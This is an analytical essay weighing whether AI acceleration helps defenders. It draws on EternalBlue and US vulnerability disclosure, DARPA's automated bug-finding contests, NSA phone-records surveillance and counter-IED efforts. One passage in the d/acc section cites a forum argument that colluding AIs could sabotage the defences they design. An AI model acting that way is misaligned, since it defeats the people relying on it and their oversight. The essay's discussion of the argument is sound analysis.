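However, criminals did use EternalBlue, and some did so before North Korea. The security company Proofpoint found that a program called Adylkuzz had been using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers since 2 May at the latest, and possibly since 24 April, ten days after the leak. After infecting a computer, Adylkuzz blocked competing malware from getting in the same way, which may have protected some machines from WannaCry. By January 2018 another mining operation, Smominru, had infected more than half a million Windows computers, partly through EternalBlue. Ransomware gangs also added the exploit to their programs. These criminals did not have to find the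 flaw or spend a year writing an exploit, because the NSA had done both. Once the tool was public, the diffusion lag, the time a capability takes to spread to anyone who wants it, was a matter of days.

### Why so many machines were still unpatched

WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft had published the patch, and most of its victims could have installed it. The security company Kaspersky found that about 98 per cent of the infected computers it detected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, however, and until 13 May it supplied new fixes for that system only to paying customers.

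Large organisations often test an update before installing it, because a bad one can stop important software from working. Hospitals also own scanners and other equipment with Windows built in, which their technicians may not be able to update. Few people outside the NSA knew how urgent this patch was. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but did not announce that thieves had a working exploit for it, and Goodin reports that NSA officials failed to convey the flaw's severity to the outside world.

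The National Audit Office found that the health department was warned of the risk of cyberattacks on the NHS a year before the attack. According to *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*, by HFMA, an association of health service finance staff, the government had asked trusts to move off Windows XP by April 2015, and in the two months before the attack the NHS's technology agency told them to patch their systems. But the department had no formal way of checking whether they had done so. Better management of the firewalls between NHS networks and the internet would have protected even the unpatched machines.

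So the NHS needed somebody to make sure that trusts installed the patch they already had, rather than a better patch or a better way of finding flaws. The backlog of flaws found by AI now poses a similar problem.

An earlier warning would have helped much more than a faster response in those 59 days. According to the former operators, the NSA already had the exploit in early 2012. If it had told Microsoft then, Windows XP would still have been supported and would have received the patch for free. Even organisations that were slow to update would have had five years to install it or replace their computers.

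### How the US government decides what to disclose

The US government has a procedure for this decision, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from around 2010, and the White House published its full rules in November 2017, after that year's attacks.

Under those rules, an agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and any with an interest in the flaw have five working days to support or oppose the first agency's recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. If they cannot agree, a board decides by majority vote. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do,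 how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for spying or police work. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the rules, defended keeping some flaws secret with reasoning close to the defensive argument for AI. He wrote that the country's ability to find criminals and "other rogue actors" and hold them to account relies on exploiting flaws in the technology everybody uses. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review. That figure offers limited reassurance, because it doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it, and the remaining 9 per cent may include the most dangerous flaws.

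Critics welcomed the new openness but wanted firmer rules. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes one critic, identified as Wilson, who objects that "This is policy not law", so any administration could easily change it. Senators had introduced a bill in May 2017 to put the process into law, but Congress never passed it. The rules also exempt some flaws that the government learns about under agreements with companies or foreign partners. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist who took part in the San Bernardino shooting, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

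Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites two other critics, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who argue that the process is poorly equipped to settle such technical and operational questions. It also points out that if other people rarely find the same flaws as the NSA, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them.

### The odds that somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret seems to do the public little harm if nobody else is likely to find it. But if criminals will probably find it next month, secrecy leaves people exposed for the sake of a short-lived tool. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how likely others are to find the same flaw and got quite different answers.

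In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a private group they call BUSBY. They believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery whenever two separate parties reported the same flaw.

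| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 200 exploits, 2002–2016 | More than 2,600 reported flaws |
| Overlap measured | Between one group's secret flaws and those that others made public | Between any two parties who reported a flaw to its maker |
| Found again within about 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Found again within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

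Part of the gap probably comes from the different kinds of flaw in each sample. People who report flaws for a reward often use similar automated tools and find the same easy ones, whereas BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws good enough to use in an operation. That makes the RAND sample the better guide to the NSA's collection, but it is small and secret, so nobody else can check it. It also doesn't show how many of a government's secret flaws its adversaries also keep secret, which is the overlap that matters most to that government. Ablon and Bogart say this overlap could be higher or lower than the figure they measured.

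Herr and colleagues' data are open to inspection, which has already led to one correction. In the first version of their paper, in July 2017, they estimated a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year and suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. By October they had found that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. They lowered the rates, removed the estimate about the government, and wrote that they could not make a strong claim about an intelligence agency's collection. Their method may miss some rediscoveries, because few people bother to report a flaw that already has a patch.

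If the lower rate of 5.76 per cent a year held, a flaw kept secret for five years would have roughly a one in four chance of someone else finding it. Ablon and Bogart found that exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public, and that the overlap reached 40 per cent over the 14 years of their data. They draw no firm conclusion about whether governments should keep flaws secret. A low rate could mean that software has so many flaws that disclosing one protects people only modestly, but some would say that any chance of an enemy finding the same flaw is too high.

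Neither rediscovery rate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue got out. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for "stockpiling" flaws that they often fail to protect, and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). Using a tool can also expose it to copying. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have copied them from an attack that the group observed.

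AI has probably made the 2017 rates too low. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. Herr and colleagues had noted that attackers are more likely to find the same flaws when they use a widely available search tool, and the same should apply to an AI model that anyone can download. Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers could also use AI to patch flaws continuously, leaving fewer for government hackers. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) argues that the VEP must change because AI will uncover so many flaws. All this weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because a flaw that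 others will soon discover is less useful to spies and more dangerous to everyone else.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

EternalBlue is strong evidence that attackers can obtain and use a capability built partly to fight terrorists, even when one of the world's most secretive agencies is guarding it. It also counts against the premises that defenders lack capability and that no cheaper measure would work as well, since earlier disclosure, better firewalls and checking that NHS trusts had installed the patch would all have reduced the harm. It is weaker evidence about how serious the non-state threat is, because states caused the worst damage.

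Most of the evidence about what the NSA gained by keeping the flaw is secret. If EternalBlue helped to stop a bombing, the NSA has not said so publicly, whereas the number of cancelled hospital appointments is public. The leak shows that keeping the flaw led to great harm, but outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence gained outweighed it.

An AI model also differs from an exploit in two ways. EternalBlue could protect the public only by gathering intelligence, and only while the public's own computers remained vulnerable. A model that finds flaws can also help to fix them, so its developer does not have to choose between using it and protecting people. A frontier model is also harder to steal and use, because it is far larger and needs expensive computers to run, while an exploit is a small program that runs on an ordinary laptop.

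The theft of an AI model could do more lasting harm, however. Microsoft's patch protected every machine that installed it from EternalBlue, except those that attackers had already entered. No patch can give the same protection against a stolen model, because the thieves can use it to look for new flaws.

Thieves gain more from a stolen tool the longer it would have taken them to get something similar anyway. By RAND's estimate, a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited might have stayed secret for years. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so stealing a frontier model would usually put criminals months ahead, but it would also shorten defenders' head start by the same amount.

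## Automated bug finding and DARPA's two contests

In December 2016, four months after the Shadow Brokers first published stolen NSA tools, Google launched OSS-Fuzz. The service looks for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports them to its maintainers rather than stockpiling them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has also held two contests for machines that find and fix flaws by themselves. These efforts are the best historical evidence that automating a hacking skill can help defenders more than attackers.

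### Fuzzing as a free service

Fuzzing means feeding a program vast numbers of malformed inputs until it fails. To fuzz a photo viewer, an engineer writes a harness, a short piece of code that passes data to the part of the program that reads image files. The fuzzer then makes random changes to valid files and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each file causes to run, keep the files that trigger new parts, and alter those further. A crash often means that the program has accessed memory it should not have, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use that error to take control of the machine.

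Attackers use fuzzing too, and can keep the crashes they find secret. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously for projects that cannot afford to. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was testing 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security flaws. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Google tells a project's developers about a flaw first and makes it public after 90 days, or 30 days after the fix comes out, whichever is earlier.

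Nobody knows how many of those 13,000 flaws attackers would have exploited. But attackers with similar fuzzers tend to find the same ones, so fixing them probably protects users better than fixing flaws that only an unusual method can find.

Language models have since extended OSS-Fuzz by writing harnesses. Each part of a program needs one, and much code never had one. SC Media reported that the model-written harnesses let OSS-Fuzz reach another 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects and find 26 bugs that Google said it could not have discovered otherwise. Harnesses written by code-bison, a Google coding model, found all 26, although the harness-writing tool also worked with the more advanced Gemini models.

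### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA wanted machines that could repair software as well as break it. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven competed for nearly $4 million in prizes at the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how the first contest worked. DARPA sent each machine a set of programs without their source code and allowed no human help. The machines looked for flaws, wrote exploits against their rivals' copies of the programs and patched their own. A machine lost points if its patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. DARPA also gave every machine's patches to its rivals, which could copy them or look for ways round them. The contest ran for more than 95 rounds.

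Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the contest. It found 67 per cent of its bugs by fuzzing and the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would send a program down a particular path. Often symbolic execution reached a promising piece of code and fuzzing then found the flaw in it. Mayhem also had to decide whether to use each patch, because leaving a flaw in place could be better than slowing a program by more than 5 per cent. According to Communications of the ACM, the top score was less than 11 per cent above the lowest.

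Mayhem then played against the best human hackers at the DEF CON conference and came last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to the organisers' results (LegitBS, 2016). But it finished less than 2 per cent behind the team above it and had often been ahead of human teams during play.

The contest showed that machines could write patches under attack, but it did not favour defence, because the machines also earned points for exploits. The programs they patched were written for the contest and ran on a special operating system, so the contest did not directly make any real software safer.

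### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, competitors no longer attacked each other, and the software was real. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with a US health research agency. The organisers planted flaws, modelled on past ones, in open-source projects such as the download tool curl. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others only a recent change to it. The fullest analysis is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at institutions that competed.

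In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Teams earned one or two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and three to six for a working patch. They earned more for submitting quickly and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

DARPA (2024) published the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gave those of the final.

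| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Teams also supplied 11 patches for the real flaws, which nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched. *Hack to the Future* (Woeste, 2026) counts 27 candidates, all of which engineers reproduced before anyone contacted the maintainers. Some did not matter for security. The developers of Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect errors when it processes documents, so a finding that only triggered an error was not a vulnerability.

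DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the average for each successful submission of any kind, including those where several teams found the same flaw. The seven teams together spent $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. One team working alone would have avoided the duplication, so the true cost of a patch is probably between the two figures. Even $8,300 is modest, since companies pay up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a single serious flaw.

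The weakest part was the quality of the patches. Zhang and colleagues had two simple coding agents patch the same flaws, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. They reviewed by hand the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38 per cent of one agent's and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The top two contest systems did better, with about 80 per cent of their patches correct. Newer models have probably improved on all these figures, but maintainers still have to check the patches.

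### What became of the systems

Teams had to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the results. But more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each relied on the contest's cloud set-up, which no longer existed, and the winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Several teams had released simpler versions or instructions for running their systems locally. Chin and colleagues built a common framework that can run such systems on an ordinary machine, moved Atlantis to it, and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of high severity.

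The teams themselves achieved more. DARPA and its partner set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. Woeste adds that the fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36 of them (58 per cent). The winners, Team Atlanta, found 25 using the new framework, and maintainers had fixed nine (36 per cent) and were working on eight more.

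Companies that run power, water and other critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, some trusted their human security teams, and others could not get permission. The main success was a project in which the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, worked with the US health department and fixed many flaws in medical devices. Infrastructure companies also benefit indirectly if their suppliers, which build products from the same open-source parts, pass on the fixes.

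In October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), an industry body that now hosts two of the contest's projects, published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI.

### Why defenders gained more

One possible reason is that DARPA rewarded patches. The team 42-b3yond-6ug scored second highest for proving flaws but came sixth overall, largely because a fault in its software kept it from submitting most of its patches. Outside the contest, AI that only finds flaws has caused trouble for maintainers. Chin and colleagues describe how curl closed its reward scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and how the developers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for sending valid bug reports without fixes. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward scheme after a surge of invalid ones (Markovic,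 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Five large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have put up $12.5 million to help open-source projects cope.

OSS-Fuzz has by far the longest record of fixed flaws, yet it has mostly left repairs to maintainers, so patches cannot be the whole explanation. Like the contest systems, it supplies an input that reliably triggers the bug, which keeps maintainers from wasting time on bugs that don't exist. Such an input seems to matter about as much as a ready-made patch.

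The results went to maintainers, whereas the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself, and this difference probably matters more. One fix by a maintainer can protect everyone who installs the update. Attackers can also download the fuzzers and the contest systems, but if maintainers have used them first, much of what attackers find will already have a fix. If a project's maintainers never run the tools or have no time to act on the results, they lose this advantage, and publishing the systems may help attackers more.

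The systems were also specialised tools built around existing models, and the teams needed surprisingly little from them. The teams spent $82,000 of their $359,000 on language models. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided the most advanced reasoning models and came second. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions, and that a system which applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Atlantis won mainly because it kept running after several rivals had stopped working.

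A gang could build a specialised tool too, so specialisation does not in itself favour defence. But it does count against the premise that defenders lack frontier capability, because most teams lacked reliable engineering instead. That engineering was also cheap to encourage, as the contest's prize fund was about $30 million, well under 1 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter.

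### What the contest owed to commercial AI

Supporters of acceleration can reply that the engineering would have achieved much less without general-purpose models, which commercial competition had produced. The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to language models. Some of these flaws lay behind code that accepted only a properly formed PDF or spreadsheet. The random changes made in fuzzing almost never produce such a file, but a language model can read the code, work out the format and write one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credit, and only one team used an open-source model that it had trained further for the contest.

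The share of planted flaws that the systems found also rose from 37 to 86 per cent in a year. Better models probably explain part of the increase, but the teams had another year to work, and the organisers changed the tasks and loosened the rules.

Newer evidence suggests that general models add to what fuzzers can find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli and BigSleep, which Google uses to check new code in Chrome's V8 engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for this kind of software, and BigSleep is an agent built on a language model. Between April and September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. Only about a quarter of the bugs they reported were the same. Comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments found it to be roughly 60 per cent. Either way, each system finds many flaws that the other misses,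 and Groß recommends using both.

So the reply is right that defenders benefited from the race to build better models, but this is less convincing as a reason to hurry now. Attackers can use general models too, and defenders gained from the contest because of who got the results and what DARPA rewarded. Most of the teams also used less than a quarter of their credit, so defenders had not exhausted the models they had. Still, a much better model could find flaws that an older one would miss however much engineering was built around it. Several contest teams told Cybersecurity Dive that they were unimpressed by the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and that their own tools were far cheaper, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

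### Defensive acceleration

DARPA sped up a defensive use of AI without training a more capable general model. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this broader principle "differential technological development."

Its best-known recent version is "d/acc", from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. His *d/acc* (2025) expands the name to "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", meaning that society should speed up technologies that improve its ability to defend itself rather than its ability to cause harm. The idea has attracted some funding.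 When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Buterin, it advertised a programme that paid people's living expenses for 12 weeks while they planned companies to build such technologies.

The main objection is that defensive progress is hard to separate from general progress. A model that becomes better at repairing code will usually become better at writing it, and probably at breaking it. In the contest, DARPA saw evidence that a system may be better at patching a flaw if it found the flaw itself. If so, a good repair tool also needs some of an attacker's skills.

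A commenter in the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* argues that if the most capable AIs were working together against people, they would also be designing the defences, and could fail to produce them or make them badly. This is a serious objection to relying on d/acc against rogue AI, but it has little bearing on defending against a ransomware gang. The forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that speeding up defensive technologies has its own risks, and that people worried about catastrophes neglect political institutions that could investigate and neutralise threats.

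The line is clearer for some kinds of work than others. An engineer who gets Atlantis running on an ordinary computer, or checks 27 reports before maintainers see them, does almost nothing to advance general AI. Training a larger general model improves both attack and defence. A model trained specifically to repair software falls in between, and its developer would need to test how much the training had also improved its ability to break into systems before deciding who should have access.

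## Counterterrorism programmes after 2001: phone records and roadside bombs

After 11 September 2001, the US government spent heavily on new ways to find terrorists and protect soldiers. Outsiders later examined two of these efforts closely: the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and a Pentagon organisation for defeating roadside bombs. Neither depended on frontier AI, but officials defended both much as people now defend accelerating AI, by arguing that the enemy was dangerous and a stronger capability would help stop it.

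### How the phone records programme worked

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 with President George W. Bush's authorisation. From May 2006 it collected them under orders from a secret court, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. The fullest account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent federal agency whose five members saw classified material.

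Some phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, covering nearly all the calls their customers made, including local ones. Each record gave the numbers involved and the date, time and length of the call, but not anyone's name or what they said. The NSA deleted a record after five years unless it had turned up in a search.

A search started from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the seed was linked to a terrorist group. The software then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), all of their contacts (the second) and all of those numbers' contacts (the third). If each number has 75 new contacts, the three hops bring in 75, 5,625 and about 420,000 numbers. The NSA used nearly 300 seeds in 2012. That year the court also let it run these searches automatically and keep all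 the results in a separate database, which the Board estimated would cover more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search that database without showing any suspicion about the number they typed in.

Investigators could already get a suspect's phone records with a subpoena, but that could take days and normally revealed only direct contacts. Phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months. The NSA's database was faster, went back further and showed indirect links. Suppose suspect A often calls B, whom investigators have no reason to suspect. If they have only A's records, they might never ask for B's, and so would not learn that B also calls C, another suspect.

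### The claim of 54 plots

Two weeks after the first leaks, President Obama said the government knew of at least 50 threats that surveillance had averted. ProPublica's *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) found no evidence that the claim was true. The NSA usually worded its claim more carefully. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, the agency wrote in July 2013 that the programmes had contributed to its understanding of terrorist activities on 54 occasions, and had "in many cases" enabled it to disrupt potential attacks. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, counted 42 of the 54 as plots. The other 12 were cases of people giving terrorists material support, such as money.

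Others dropped these qualifications, and the NSA sometimes did too. ProPublica reports that a slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". According to New America, a think tank, the chairman of the House intelligence committee told Congress that the programmes had stopped attacks 54 times. At a Senate hearing, Patrick Leahy put it to Alexander that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

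The figure also combined the domestic phone records programme with a second one, under Section 702 of a different law, which collects the contents of emails and phone calls when the target is a foreigner abroad. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the domestic phone records.

### What the Board found in the twelve cases

The Board studied those 12 cases and sorted them by how the phone records had helped. Some cases fall into more than one category.

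| How the phone records could help | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators set priorities in an emergency | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

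Officials defending the phone records programme most often cited a plot to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted urgent emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he realised the police were watching him and abandoned the plot. The only concrete thing the FBI got from the phone records was a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices. It already knew about the accomplice and did not arrest him until the following January.

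The records arguably identified a new suspect in only one case. In 2007, the NSA noticed an indirect link between a Somali terrorist group and a phone number in San Diego. The number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, and a court later convicted him and three others of sending the group money. None of them faced charges of planning an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had come up in other investigations, so the Board thought agents might well have found him without the phone records.

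Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks. Early in 2000, Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing where he was. But it knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies only for records of calls to that number. The CIA also knew who Mihdhar was and that he had a US visa, yet it did not tell the FBI or add him to a watchlist. The Board called this "a failure to connect the dots, not a failure to collect enough dots".

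This is strong evidence against premise 2 of the defensive argument, that defence lacks capability rather than something else. It also counts against premise 6, that no cheaper or safer measure would do as well, because the Board saw little sign that requesting only particular suspects' records would have produced worse results. The programme gives more support to premise 4, that defenders can use the capability in time. Analysts could search the records almost instantly, and in four urgent cases the NSA quickly passed numbers to the FBI, but none of those numbers helped to disrupt an attack. The Zazi case supports premise 1, that the threat is serious.

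### How defenders of the programme replied

Supporters saw value in ruling out a domestic link. If a cell in Europe has no American contacts, the FBI can send its agents elsewhere, which matters when an attack may be close. The Board accepted that this was useful but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's phone records, since the benefit came in cases where there was no threat to the United States.

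Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. Seven years is a short time to judge a defence against rare attacks, but people did attempt attacks in those years, and the programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

The Board agreed that intelligence builds up over time and that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. Three of the five members still recommended ending the programme, because it was so intrusive and, in their view, had no adequate legal basis. The other two disagreed.

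New America reached a similar conclusion from 225 terrorism cases, finding that the phone records had helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of them, or about four. A reply published by Lawfare called that study "fatally flawed". The study did leave out any help that came after an investigation began, but the Board, which had access to secret evidence, looked at later help too and also found little.

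### The replacement programme and Section 702

Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could get those within two hops of an approved number. In statements attached to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, members wrote that this programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. According to the board, it produced 15 intelligence reports and gave the FBI information it did not already have in only two instances. The cost was therefore about $7 million per report, or $50 million per instance of new information. The NSA also kept receiving faulty data despite repeated fixes, and by 2020 it had stopped using the programme.

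These figures do not show how the original programme would have performed, because the replacement collected far fewer records. People were also moving from phone calls to messaging apps, which leave no call record with a phone company.

Section 702 has a much better record than the phone records programme. Surveillance of this kind exposed Zazi, because the NSA was reading the emails of a courier it already suspected. In a second report in July 2014, the Board judged the programme valuable and credited it with helping to uncover plots and suspects previously unknown to the government. An analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's records is sharply critical of the phone records programme but says there is "little question" that Section 702 is effective. Section 702 had a role in 4.4 per cent of New America's cases, more than twice the share for the phone records. Some privacy advocates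 object to it because it also picks up Americans' messages to foreign targets.

New surveillance capabilities sometimes helped to stop terrorists. The one that let analysts read what particular suspects were writing was more useful than the one that collected a little information about nearly everybody.

### Bombs, jammers and armour

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, roadside bombs and other improvised explosive devices (IEDs) became the leading killer of American troops there, and later in Afghanistan. No single body coordinated the Pentagon's response before 2006, according to *Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which received about $18 billion over its first six years. It paid for equipment to defeat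 the bombs, intelligence work against the people behind them, and training for troops.

Many early bombs in Iraq had radio triggers made from garage-door openers, car keys or mobile phones. The bomb maker's accomplice would send the signal when a convoy passed. The military responded with jammers, which block the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

As jammers spread, bomb makers first tried other frequencies and then turned to triggers that didn't use radio. Some ran a wire to a person hiding nearby. Others used pressure plates, or sensors that detected the heat of a passing vehicle. Troops countered the heat sensors by carrying a hot decoy on a pole in front of the vehicle, so the bomb went off too early. Bomb makers then aimed the charge further back. In Afghanistan they often packed home-made explosive into plastic containers with very little metal, which made the bombs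 hard to find with a metal detector.

Jamming still helped, because it forced bomb makers to use triggers that were riskier or less selective. Someone using a wire had to stay close to the bomb, where soldiers might see the wire or catch the person. A farmer's truck could set off a pressure plate as easily as a military one could. The jammers also had to stay switched on, because without them the radio bombs would have come back. But counting blocked signals would overstate the benefit.

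Bomb makers were also faster. They could change a trigger with cheap parts in days or weeks, while the Pentagon had to design, test, buy and ship each countermeasure. This is the difficulty behind premise 4.

Armour was harder to get round because it works however a bomb is triggered. The military's mine-resistant ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles sit high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast to the sides. Bomb makers responded with larger bombs and with charges that fire a slug of metal through armour, but those took more explosive or more skill. The Pentagon spent more than $40 billion on MRAPs, mostly outside JIEDDO's budget. Marine officers in Iraq urgently asked for more than a thousand in early 2005, but the Pentagon did not buy them in large numbers until 2007. Engineers already knew how to build such vehicles in 2005, because South Africa had used similar hulls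 since the 1970s.

Attacking the networks behind the bombs also worked, regardless of how the bombs were triggered. Technicians recovered fingerprints from tape and circuit boards and matched them to people troops had detained or registered. Analysts traced suppliers and paymasters, and soldiers raided their houses. Capturing a skilled bomb maker could prevent many attacks, at least until someone replaced him.

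Premise 2 therefore fits roadside bombs better than phone records. In 2003 most troops lacked jammers and adequate armour, and no change in how agencies shared information would have made up for that. But they needed specific equipment for specific dangers, and some of that equipment already existed.

### What the audits and casualty figures can show

GAO spent years trying to establish what JIEDDO's money had achieved. GAO's *Defense Management* examined $1.34 billion of funding for 24 projects in the first half of the 2007 financial year, and found that JIEDDO's controls were too weak to ensure that its financial information was accurate. Government Executive's *GAO faults effort to counter roadside bombs* (October 2009) reported that JIEDDO still had no way to measure its effectiveness. Members of Congress from both parties were frustrated.

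The next year GAO wrote, in a passage quoted by Inside Defense, that JIEDDO had measures of output but no reliable measure of its overall effect. Output would be the number of jammers it delivered, for example, and effect would be the number of soldiers who survived because of them. GAO acknowledged that effect is difficult to measure. It had also credited JIEDDO with improving its management, including its strategic planning.

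The Pentagon's inspector general later examined 95 projects that JIEDDO's successor had continued or ended between 2012 and 2015, according to Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016). It found that officials had made the decision without a proper assessment in only eight of them, partly because military units had not sent in enough data. Those eight cost $112.5 million, about 7 per cent of the $1.6 billion total. These audits show that for years the Pentagon could not tell how well its spending was working, but none of them shows that the equipment failed.

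Casualty figures do not settle the question either. American deaths from roadside bombs in Iraq fell steeply after mid-2007, as MRAPs were arriving. But the United States had also sent more troops, many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, and a large Shia militia had declared a ceasefire. In Afghanistan, deaths from these bombs rose until 2010 even though troops were better equipped, because there were many more troops and bombs.

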